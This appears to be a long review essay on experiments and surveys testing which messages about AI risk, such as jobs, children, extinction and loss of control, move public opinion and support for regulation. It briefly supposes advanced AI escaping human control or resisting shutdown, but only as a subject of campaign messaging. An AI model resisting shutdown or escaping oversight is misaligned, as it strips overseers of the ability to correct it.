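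Recent news may also have affected the ranking. Two months earlier, newspapers had covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot, and focus group participants kept bringing up his case and that of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security raised the scores for weapons of mass destruction.

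People in the focus groups cared a lot about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political matter. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs can therefore rank first without making anyone more likely to sign a petition, which was the outcome the researchers cared about.

### What last place can't show

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that messages about existential risk are "ineffective". Their test can't establish this because it had no control group and didn't measure participants' views before and after the messages.

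Two invented scenarios show the problem. In both, 20% of people would sign a petition for AI regulation if they read nothing.

| | Would sign after the jobs message | Would sign after the existential message |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 30% | 26% |
| Scenario B | 19% | 15% |

Both messages work in scenario A and backfire in scenario B. If people's picks perfectly matched the effects, MaxDiff would rank the jobs message first in both scenarios. A campaigner could use both messages for different audiences in scenario A but should use neither in scenario B.

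A message that ranks low can still have an effect. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential risk made readers think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, though they still rated present harms higher.

MaxDiff scores depend on how consistently people prefer one message to another as well as on how strongly they prefer it, so a large gap between two scores doesn't necessarily mean a strong preference. If everyone found the jobs message very slightly more compelling than the existential one, they would choose it over the other every time, and the two scores could end up far apart.

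Scores also depend on what else is on the list. Existential risk was ranked against threats to children and livelihoods, which are hard to beat. It might have finished in the middle of a list that included copyright or the energy use of data centers. Loss of control was not a separate theme, so the test provides little evidence about whether people would prefer a message about AI escaping human control to one about AI killing everyone.

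A randomized trial could answer some of these questions. Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, described one in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The group planned to show people messages about different harms, such as job losses, surveillance and existential risk, and to measure both their intentions and their actions, including whether they signed a petition.

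*extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a preregistered trial of campaign messages, run in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

This supports the low ranking of extinction, in a different country and with a better design. It gives less support to the ranking of jobs, which came well behind a theme that the American test left out. The index still doesn't show whether extinction messages work at all, because the post doesn't compare any of the messages with a control group. A score of 14 could mean a small positive effect. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a September 2026 poll in which almost one in four Britons said that such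 warnings had made them use AI less or stop. People are poor judges of why they changed their habits, but the figure suggests that the warnings reach some people.

### Judging a message and being persuaded by it

MaxDiff would still be useful to campaigners if the messages people find compelling were also the ones that persuade them. Communication researchers have argued for years about whether this is true, mostly for health campaigns.

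One side relies on correlations. The meta-analysis *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people judged a message to be and their attitude toward what it recommended. This figure is higher than the raw correlation because it is corrected for measurement error. People who think highly of a message tend to agree with it, but they may have agreed before they read it.

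Two of the data sets in *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, with 202 and 204 people, concern messages that try to frighten the audience, so they are closer to extinction warnings than most of this literature. The analysis favored the view that judging a message effective leads to persuasion. But these two data sets recorded answers at a single point in time, so they can't show which came first without further assumptions.

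*Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) raises a more basic objection. A campaigner wants to know which of two messages is more persuasive, and a correlation across people can't show that. An invented example shows why. Two kinds of reader rate messages A and B out of ten, and a researcher records how many points each message moves their views.

| | Rating of A | Change after A | Rating of B | Change after B |
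|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting readers | 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Suspicious readers | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Trusting readers rate both messages higher and change their views more, so ratings and changes in view are correlated. The correlation across the four pairs of numbers is 0.6, higher than in the meta-analysis. But readers rate A higher even though B changes their views twice as much, so a campaigner who relied on the ratings would choose the less persuasive message.

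The objection means that the usual evidence for trusting MaxDiff rankings doesn't support them, although this ranking could still be right. To find out whether such rankings predict persuasion, researchers would have to test many pairs of messages and count how often the preferred one was also the more persuasive.

The question respondents answer also matters. In a study of anti-smoking messages by Baig, Gottfredson and colleagues (2020), people's opinion of a message was closely related to how much attention they paid, while their opinion of its effect on them was related to later outcomes, including attempts to quit. This gives some hope for MaxDiff if the question is about action. Trippenbach and colleagues describe their task both as picking the most compelling message and as finding the one most likely to make people act, but a respondent can easily find a message compelling without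 expecting to act on it.

Campaigners don't need to follow people for months to get better evidence. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results within 317 studies and found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behavior. A campaign could randomly assign people to one message or none, ask whether they support a law, and get a decent idea of which message would work best in practice. In *Examining the Longitudinal Relationship between Perceived and Actual Message Effectiveness*, Ma, Gottfredson O'Shea and colleagues used a similar design to compare judgments of messages' effectiveness with their real effects. They showed 1,514 American adolescents either anti-vaping ads or control videos at three visits over three weeks. A version for AI risk would need only different videos and questions.

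Even a good experiment might find only small differences in how persuasive the messages are. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices, such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses, and found small average differences. These are mostly choices about how to present a case, so the choice of whether to warn about extinction or unemployment could matter more. Still, a message that clearly wins a MaxDiff ranking may be only slightly more persuasive than the one ranked last.

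Messaging strategist Anat Shenker-Osorio argues that most message tests, including randomized trials, fail to reflect how people encounter campaigns (Cross Tabs podcast, *Say What You're For, with Anat Shenker-Osorio*, 2025). Respondents in the American test read 60 short messages in a row because the survey asked them to. Outside a survey, a campaign first has to get people's attention, and an extinction warning might be better at that than a sentence about jobs.

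### Three explanations borrowed from psychology

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why people might reject warnings about existential risk:

- People avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people defensive, so they dismiss the message and cling to what they already believe.
- People underestimate exponential growth. They may find it unrealistic that AI could improve itself faster and faster, and so see no hurry to regulate it.
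- People engage more with information that they can relate to themselves. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and most people know of one only from films like *The Terminator*.

All three are plausible, but according to the paper's limitations section, they are inferred from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence for AI. The message test can't provide that evidence, because different causes can produce the same low score.

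The first explanation fits the results poorly. The weapons of mass destruction theme also involves mass death, but it ranked above inequality and mental health. The focus groups associated the children theme most strongly with two suicides. If reminders of death were enough to make people reject a message, both themes should have done badly too.

Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a similar puzzle in a footnote. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, changed public opinion even though most viewers had no experience of nuclear weapons. They reply that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many people remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is a reasonable defense of the third explanation, but it doesn't support the first, since people who remember bombed cities have been strongly reminded of death.

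Lack of personal reference seems the most promising of the three explanations, since it fits both the film and the high scores for jobs and children. If extinction warnings fail because they are abstract, campaigners could test more concrete ones, such as a description of what happens to one family or one town. Exponential growth seems less relevant, because readers can understand a one-sentence warning that AI may kill everyone without imagining how fast AI will improve.

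### From chatbot harms to rules on catastrophic risk

Trippenbach and colleagues care about the choice of message because the public gives AI less weight than other problems. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI less important than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* similarly says that large majorities want developers to be more careful, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them.

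People do worry about AI when a pollster asks about it. In the Seismic survey, 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that most people see AI as one part of an economic and political system that already treats them badly. A campaign could therefore link AI to problems that people already consider important, such as unemployment, instead of trying to make AI a higher priority.

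The trend in concern about loss of control is less clear. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says Seismic found that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, write that various polls show it holding steady at around 60%, and they cite the same survey. The figures may come from different questions. Until someone reconciles them, neither is good evidence that existential warnings have failed.

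The paper also uses Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" rose when scientists and executives signed the extinction statement in May 2023, but stayed very low. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news of individual deaths, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until the coverage of Adam Raine's death in August 2025. This is suggestive, but his death also led to a lawsuit, which gave people another reason to look up the rules. The paper concedes that search data are volatile and may not predict lasting involvement.

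Seismic also sorted respondents into 20 groups by their attitudes, and recommends two that were both worried about AI and likely to take civic action. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" worry mainly about their own jobs and finances. "World Guardians" worry more about society, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI. In focus groups, the urbanites connected AI in the economy with a wider loss of control to the rich and to technology executives. This differs from AI escaping its developers' control, but a campaigner could plausibly start with the first concern and move to the second.

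The hope is that campaigns about present harms will lead to rules on catastrophic risk. The campaigns would first make AI a more important issue to voters. Politicians would then respond to pressure from several groups at once, as they did when worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy merged into "the environment". Finally, they would pass measures broad enough to cover catastrophic risks too. After a suicide linked to a chatbot, for instance, a legislature might require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers.

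The last step looks weakest. A test of how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager won't show whether a more advanced system would resist being shut down. The law could create an agency able to run both tests, but someone would have to assign it the second. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that politicians might settle for age limits and content warnings, which could calm the public without building any capacity to handle larger risks. They also warn that companies might fight back by calling the campaign a moral panic.

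The second step has problems too. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, measuring both their opinions and their signatures on Change.org petitions. They conclude that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people. A campaign that blames the rich and technology executives for AI's harms, as some focus group participants did, could make the issue more political but attract fewer signatures.

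Trippenbach and colleagues nevertheless call mobilization around everyday harms "necessary", arguing that politicians won't act against powerful interests unless the public cares about the issue. But according to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a three-person team at ControlAI, a British campaign group, talked about catastrophic risk directly to members of Parliament and persuaded more than a hundred of them, from several parties, to back AI safety measures in public. Britain's AI bill has stalled, so the case doesn't refute the claim that legislation needs public pressure, but it does suggest that the best message for legislators may differ from the best one for voters.

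## Fear and hope in messages about extinction

For her master's degree at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger ran an experiment in which some people read a frightening article about existential risk and others read a hopeful one on the same subject. The experiment included a control group and questions about policy, so it comes closer to showing whether warnings about existential risk do any good, which a ranking of messages can't show.

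Roniger did the work over one summer, most likely in 2023. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article she wrote, and the control group read none of them. In all three articles, she explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses them or they get out of control.

- The fear article covered only the risks.
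- The hope article concentrated on promising efforts to reduce them.
- The mixed article moved from fear to hope.

Participants then reported the emotions they felt while reading. They rated the levels of existential and "large-scale" risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), and estimated how likely each was within five and ten years.

Two policy questions followed the wording of 2023 polls by Rethink Priorities, a research organization. One asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The other asked about a six-month pause on some AI development. Participants also said how likely they were to read or talk about AI risk in the next six months.

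### Different winners for different outcomes

| Outcome | Largest effect | How clear the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Fear, then mixed, then hope | The groups differed significantly |
| Support for a federal regulator | Hope | All three articles beat the control group, but did not differ significantly from each other |
| Support for a six-month pause | Fear | Fear had the clearest effect |
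| Intention to read and talk about the risks | Fear and hope | Both beat the control group, by small amounts |

The fear article cut the share of people who called existential risk "extremely low" to a third of the control group's, and raised the share who called it "extremely high" from 2% to 9%. With 300 people per group, the latter is a rise from about 6 people to 27, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 11 percentage points. The effect was limited, since 91% of those who read the fear article still chose a lower rating.

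All three articles raised support for regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by Trippenbach and colleagues that messages about existential risk are "ineffective". However, Roniger's participants read a whole article, and a campaign slogan might raise support much less.

It is unclear whether hope increases support for regulation more than fear does. The hope group had the highest average support, but the differences between the three articles could easily be due to chance. If people rated their support from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.6 (an invented scale and standard deviation), a gap between two groups of 300 would have to exceed about 0.26 points to be statistically significant. The hope article could therefore have a useful advantage that the study was too small to confirm, or no advantage.

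Support for a pause followed a different pattern, with more support among people who felt more fear and less among people who felt more hope. Women and older people also supported it more. One plausible explanation is that good news about safety efforts makes regulation look worthwhile but a halt look unnecessary. *Fear and collective efficacy under abstract risk*, a theoretical essay without data of its own, offers another. It suggests that many people in AI safety favor a global moratorium because it is the only immediate solution that seems likely to work. If the public thinks similarly, frightened readers may not need an explanation of how a pause would help. Roniger's study can't separate these explanations.

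### Why a warning may need a remedy

Roniger explains the regulation result by saying that readers need both to feel threatened and to believe that regulation would work. This explanation resembles the extended parallel process model, a theory of fear appeals that the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. A fear appeal is a message that frightens people about a danger and recommends a way to avoid it.

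According to the theory, people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If they don't feel threatened enough, they have little reason to act. If they do feel threatened enough, their response depends on whether they believe the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they believe they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

People who feel threatened and believe they can do something about it try to deal with the danger. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* calls this "danger control" and gives looking for information and planning to get vaccinated as examples. People who feel threatened but helpless manage their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or rejecting the message, which is called "fear control". *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving*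 gives the example of a driver who responds to a frightening message by deciding that he can text safely.

Rejecting extinction warnings to avoid thinking about death is a fear-control response. If this were the main reaction to Roniger's fear article, more of its readers should have called the risk extremely low, but far fewer did. There was still some resistance, as readers found the fear article less credible than the hope article, which partly offset the fear article's effect on perceived risk. Credibility also depends on the audience. Engagious found that warnings from AI company leaders failed to convince conservatives.

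The theory needs some adjustment for AI because a smoker can quit, but a voter can't regulate AI alone. Roniger asked how effective regulation would be, which is a question about response efficacy. Self-efficacy would be the belief that signing a petition or calling a representative could help bring about regulation. That belief may have little effect on the opinions people give in a survey, but it could strongly affect whether they give an hour of their time to a campaign.

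### What research on health and safety campaigns supports

Threatening messages do make people afraid. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) combined experiments on road safety and found a correlation of 0.64 between seeing a threatening message and feeling afraid. With groups of equal size, this corresponds to a very large difference in fear between the groups, about 1.7 standard deviations.

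Researchers disagree about whether fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces the dispute back several decades. Opponents say fear makes people defensive and the appeals work only in rare cases, while supporters say the appeals improve attitudes, intentions and behavior. Public health bodies are also split, with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favoring fear appeals and the Drug Free Action Alliance considering them ineffective.

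The evidence is better for messages that also offer a remedy. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* cites a meta-analysis in which fear appeals based on Witte's theory had positive effects on health behavior. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* compared four messages with different levels of threat and efficacy, and only the one high in both made people perceive a greater threat. Roniger's fear article, by contrast, raised perceived risk the most without describing any remedy. Perhaps young people already know the case against e-cigarettes, while many of Roniger's participants were reading about existential risk for the first time.

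Effects on attitudes are also easier to find than effects on behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved information seeking, word of mouth, attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behavior, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Roniger found small effects on intentions to read and talk about AI risk, and these may overstate what people went on to do.

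### Which links Roniger randomized

The articles differed in content as well as mood, since only the hope article included information about ways to reduce the risk. As with Hoes and Gilardi's sets of headlines, random assignment can't show which part of an article caused its effect.

| | No remedies described | Remedies described |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong stress on danger** | Fear article | Mixed article |
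| **Weaker stress on danger** | No article | Hope article |

Under Witte's theory, the "hope" article may be closer to a complete fear appeal than the "fear" article, because it contained both a threat and a remedy. The mixed article fits that description best. If a remedy makes a frightening message more persuasive, the mixed article should have raised support for regulation more than the fear article did, but their effects did not differ significantly. This comparison is the closest the study comes to testing the theory directly, and the result is inconclusive.

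Roniger's evidence for the role of perceived effectiveness comes from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a message's effect passes through some belief or emotion. It multiplies two numbers:

$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b$$

Here *a* is the article's effect on the belief, and *b* is the difference in policy support between people who are one point apart on that belief. If the hope article raises belief in regulation's effectiveness by 0.5 points, and each additional point of belief is associated with 0.4 points more support for regulation, the indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points.

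Random assignment means *a* can be read as a causal effect, but *b* is only a correlation. People who trust the government may expect regulation to work and also support it for other reasons. If trust accounts for half of the 0.4, the true indirect effect is 0.1. People might also support regulation first and then say that it would work. The same problem affects Roniger's finding that fear is the main path to higher perceived risk, because people who already thought AI was dangerous may have found the article more frightening.

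*Understanding support for AI regulation (2025)*, a larger survey, has the same limitation. It found that people's judgment of whether current EU regulation is appropriate was among the strongest predictors of their support for legal requirements on AI. Roniger measured a different belief. A campaign that says regulators are failing could encourage people to support stricter rules because they think the current ones are too weak, or to oppose them because they think no rules could work.

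To test the link properly, researchers could give everyone the same frightening article and add a paragraph for a randomly chosen group on how a regulator would reduce the risk. If support rose only in that group, belief in the remedy would be the likely reason.

### Roniger's own cautions

This was Roniger's first study of this kind, and she describes it as "highly imperfect". She says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose the right statistical analyses. The study had at least ten outcomes, counting each risk rating separately, and its four groups can be paired in six ways. That makes at least 60 possible comparisons, enough to expect about three false positives if the articles had no effect.

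She recommends that future studies question people both before and after they read. Her study didn't need a pre-test to estimate average effects, but one would have made the estimates more precise. If answers before and after reading had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first answer would cut the unexplained variation by about half, which would improve precision about as much as doubling the number of participants. A pre-test would also show more clearly who changed their minds. However, the first round of questions could reveal the study's purpose and increase demand effects.

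Republicans illustrate why it matters whose views a message changes. According to Roniger, they already perceived more risk from AI but were less supportive of regulating it, so greater worry doesn't necessarily produce greater support. In Witte's terms, they may perceive a high threat but doubt the remedy, or they may simply object to federal agencies, which the question mentioned. A campaign that frightened them further might not increase their support for regulation, while one that proposed legal liability for developers might be more effective. Roniger did not test this, and she says it is hard to draw firm recommendations from her study alone.

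### Later experiments on emotion and AI

Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 are consistent with Roniger on some points, but they measured different outcomes. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger ran two preregistered experiments in Germany in August 2025 (*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, 2026). Participants read an article that stressed either AI's risks or its progress, and the researchers measured fear, hope and trust in AI as a source of scientific information.

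In the first experiment, with 862 people, the progress article raised trust by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale when it described a medical chatbot in neutral terms. Neither fear nor hope explained the increase, which almost disappeared when the article stressed the chatbot's warmth or precision.

In the second experiment, 868 people read about AI and labor shortages and then used a chatbot. Which article they read had no clear overall effect on trust, but the progress article reduced fear, and people who felt less fear tended to report more trust. This indirect effect was 0.054 points, less than 1% of the scale's range. Neither experiment detected an indirect effect through hope, although both were probably too small to find weak indirect effects. Roniger likewise found that the hope article's lead on regulation didn't seem to come from feelings of hope.

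*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI (2026)* gives hope a larger role. Its two preregistered experiments found that messages about agreement among scientists increased support for AI. The part of this effect that ran through hope was stronger among people who thought scientists could work together effectively. This fits the idea that hope depends on a believable remedy, but the experiments measured support for AI, not for restrictions on it.

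In *Expertise and emotion*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed 102 university students in China negative social media posts about AI. More emotionally intense posts affected the students' anxiety about AI, but also had the unintended effect of making AI seem more useful. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines may have worked similarly when they made AI seem more capable of harm in general.

None of these experiments repeats Roniger's comparison of fear and hope in messages about existential risk, so her results for regulation and a pause have not been replicated. Research on other policies suggests that emotion can influence political opinions. *Emotions and Policy Views* (Algan, Davoine and colleagues, 2025), an incomplete draft, reports two nationwide US experiments that used videos to induce positive or negative emotions. Negative emotions increased support for protectionism and restrictive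 immigration policies. If the same is true of AI, a frightening article could raise support for a pause partly because of the mood it creates, even among readers who learn nothing new about the risk.

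## Before-and-after tests of arguments, news items and a book talk

Roniger recommended questioning people before and after they read a message. Several small studies do this, but most lack a control group like hers.

Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 people in the main one. They published the results in September 2024 as *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Respondents estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one argument that AI is dangerous, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the likelihood again. Grace and Young call the poll "small and scrappy" and say they did no careful analysis or error checking.

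### Counterarguments reversed the result

In the first round, far more people lowered their estimates than raised them, often while calling the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young eventually attributed this to the counterarguments they had listed under each argument. Estimates rose overall in the second and fourth rounds, when they left the counterarguments out.

| | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | No change |
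|---|---|---|---|
| With counterarguments (40 people) | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Without counterarguments (main round, 500 people) | 20% | 15% | 65% |

About the same share of people raised their estimates either way. The counterarguments seem to have mainly affected people who would otherwise have kept their first answer, but 40 people are too few to be sure.

The fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Of those 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 80 surveys (P ≈ 0.01). In the main round, roughly 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them (P ≈ 0.07). The evidence that counterarguments lowered estimates is therefore stronger than the evidence that the arguments alone raised them, despite the much smaller sample. But Grace and Young compared separate rounds and did not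 assign the counterarguments at random, so some other difference between the rounds may have contributed.

The counterarguments were short. According to the "second species" argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so AI systems with better abilities would dominate humans. One reply listed there is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't clearly dominated them. No response follows, so a respondent who read to the end finished on a reason not to worry. A reader of the survey post suggested adding a response after each counterargument, which might cancel the effect or reverse it again.

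### A small rise and three answer formats

Without counterarguments, the average estimate in the main round rose by "about 1.3%". Grace and Young don't say whether they mean percentage points, though this is the more natural reading. The change is small either way. Estimates averaged 24%, so the rise would take the average to about 25.3% if it is in percentage points, or about 24.3% if it is relative.

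The answer format made a large difference to the results. Some respondents typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. People who used the slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. People who used buttons gave much lower initial estimates. Young thinks the buttons for "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

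To average the button answers, Grace and Young had to turn each range into a number, and they used something like the geometric mean. For the 5–25% button this is:

$$\sqrt{5 \times 25} \approx 11\%$$

The ordinary midpoint is 15%. These two reasonable ways of coding one button differ by almost 4 points, three times the average change the arguments produced.

### Human misuse did better than rogue AI

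The main round tested ten arguments about AI risk. The table groups them by how much they raised people's estimates.

| Effect on estimates | Argument | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to impose a future that others find catastrophic |
| | Catastrophic tools | AI helps people develop and obtain other dangerous technologies |
| | Speed | Events move too fast for humans to control |
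| Middling | Second species | AI dominates humans as humans dominate animals |
| | Competent non-aligned agents | AI systems with harmful goals gain the power to pursue them |
| | Inferiority | Humans hand most decisions to AI because it makes them better |
| Small | Black boxes | Developers don't understand how their systems work |
| | Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that harms everyone |
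| | Large impacts | Large changes bring large risks |
| Worst | Expert opinion | Experts consider an AI catastrophe a real possibility |

Grace and Young describe the top three as arguments about normal human processes getting out of hand, and the middle three as arguments about "bad new agents". Respondents may find it easier to imagine people causing a catastrophe with AI than AI systems causing one by themselves. The ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues fits this explanation, since their respondents preferred messages about weapons of mass destruction to ones about existential risk.

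The results do not favor either the loss-of-control or the extinction framing. AI Impacts labels both the speed and inferiority arguments "loss of control", but one did well and the other was middling. The outcome question also combined extinction with disempowerment, so the answers can't show whether people came to consider extinction or disempowerment more likely.

Chance could account for much of how the arguments ranked. About 45 people read each argument in the main round. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure), the average effects of two arguments would have to differ by more than 6 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The average rise across all the arguments was only about 1.3 points.

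The expert-opinion argument's last place has a simpler explanation. According to a comment on the post, the text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to human extinction. The median respondent's estimate was 11%, so many people learned that experts were less worried than they themselves were. Someone who began at 20% could sensibly lower their estimate after reading this. A text quoting experts who consider catastrophe likely might have done much better.

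Grace and Young also included an eleventh argument as a control. They introduced it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It did better than only two of the ten real arguments at raising estimates, yet respondents rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Perhaps they were convinced that AI would produce a lot of music but saw no threat in it. This is another reason not to rely on rankings of how compelling people find a message, such as the MaxDiff test of campaign messages.

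### News items on extinction and a pause

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of existential risks, tested whole articles and videos. In the first study, Alexia Georgiadis questioned 500 American and Dutch residents in December 2022, in ten surveys of 50 people each. Each respondent watched or read one item, such as a video of Elon Musk's warnings, a CNN segment on Stephen Hawking or a short *Vox* article. The Observatory's *Paper Summary* also lists two articles from the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

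Before and after the item, participants named the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century and estimated the probability that AI would do so. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. It rose by 4.8 points more after videos than after articles, and women's estimates rose more than men's.

Georgiadis counted people as more aware if they named AI for the first time or moved it up their list. By this measure, awareness rose in 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the item, and in 40% on average. Much of this rise could be due to short-term memory. Someone who has just watched a video about AI wiping out humanity will easily think of AI when asked what might do so, even if the video didn't convince her. The Observatory did not check how long the effect lasted.

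The measure also groups people who moved AI down their list with people who didn't change. The study applied the same rule to the probability estimates. By that rule, the AI Impacts survey results would have shown greater awareness in 20% of respondents, without showing that 15% lowered their estimates. A commenter raised this problem, and the Observatory replied that the full paper also analyzes average changes, which avoid it.

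In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans and added a question asking them to rate their concern from 0 to 10. The effects on the extinction estimate are approximate.

| Item | More aware | Extinction estimate | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* on stopping AI from going rogue | 52% | +8 points | +1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | 48% | +9 | +1.5 |
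| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 48% | +9 | +1.3 |
| *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 48% | +11 | +1.3 |
| *Time*, Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | 30–48% | +4 | +1.3 |
| Fox News article on AI wiping out humanity | About 30% | +4 | +0.9 |
| Fox News video on the White House's response | About 30% | +8 | +0.7 |

The two *Time* articles come closest to comparing framings. Yudkowsky warns that superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth, while Barten and Yampolskiy emphasize that AI may become uncontrollable. Yudkowsky's article raised the extinction estimate by about 7 points more, but both articles raised concern by the same amount. This is roughly what we would expect if each article mainly affected belief in the danger it described. The difference may also be due to chance. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points (again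 invented), a gap of 7 points between groups of 50 would have a P value of about 0.08.

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more effective. Fewer than two-thirds of those who saw the Fox News items expressed some trust in the channel, compared with more than 80% for *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*. But the items also differed in content. The Fox video was about the White House's response to concerns about AI, so it may have been less suited to persuading people that AI might kill them. A commenter on the first study also noted that people on Prolific, where the Observatory found its participants, are unusually liberal. The Fox items might be more effective with the channel's own audience.

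### Support for the pause that the items proposed

Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports how the April items affected support for a six-month pause on training systems more advanced than GPT-4, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time. Respondents could answer yes, no or maybe.

| | Yes before | Yes after | Yes or maybe before | Yes or maybe after |
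|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies should pause | 24% | 39% | 61% | 73% |
| The government should impose a pause if companies don't | 22% | 35% | 56% | 69% |

These changes are large, but they don't show that worry about extinction caused support for a pause. Support was highest after the CNN and CNBC items, when 54% wanted companies to pause. In both items, an AI expert argued for a pause. Viewers may have agreed with the expert without becoming much more worried about extinction. Roniger's fear article also raised support for a pause, and because her study had a control group, it is better evidence that a frightening message can raise support.

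The items also raised people's stated likelihood of voting in a referendum on the pause. The increase was 1.5 points out of 10 after the CNN video and Yudkowsky's article, but 0.1 after the Fox News article and 0.3 after the Fox News video.

### What is lost without a control group

Suppose the average extinction estimate rises from 14% to 20% after people watch a video. To separate the video's effect from the effect of answering twice, researchers would ask a randomly chosen control group the same questions twice, with an unrelated video in between. The treatment effect is then:

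$$(\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{message}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{control}}$$

If the control group's estimate rose from 14% to 17%, the video's effect would be 3 points, half the 6-point before-and-after change. The effect would be zero if the control group's estimate also rose to 20%, and more than 6 points if it fell.

AI Impacts had something close to such a control group in the music argument, but Grace and Young report only the argument's rank, not how far it moved the average estimate. The Observatory's studies have no equivalent. Comparisons between the Observatory's items are more reliable than the total change, because everyone answered twice and any effect of answering twice should be similar for every item. This holds only if participants were randomly assigned to items.

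Outside events have little effect on participants' answers during a five-minute video, but they can have a large effect between studies. The share of participants who named AI as an extinction risk before seeing any material rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. The Observatory plausibly attributes this rise to news coverage of ChatGPT, but it misreports the increase as 178% instead of 78%.

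Rethink Priorities found a similar share in Britain in 2024, estimating that 9% of adults named AI unprompted. More recently, Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* put the American share at about a quarter. Most people tested in 2022 and 2023 did not yet connect AI with extinction, and the same items might have less effect on people who already do.

### An evening at Harvard

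On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed the subject with Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then took audience questions. Soares and Kestin evaluated the event themselves in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which reports how the audience's views changed.

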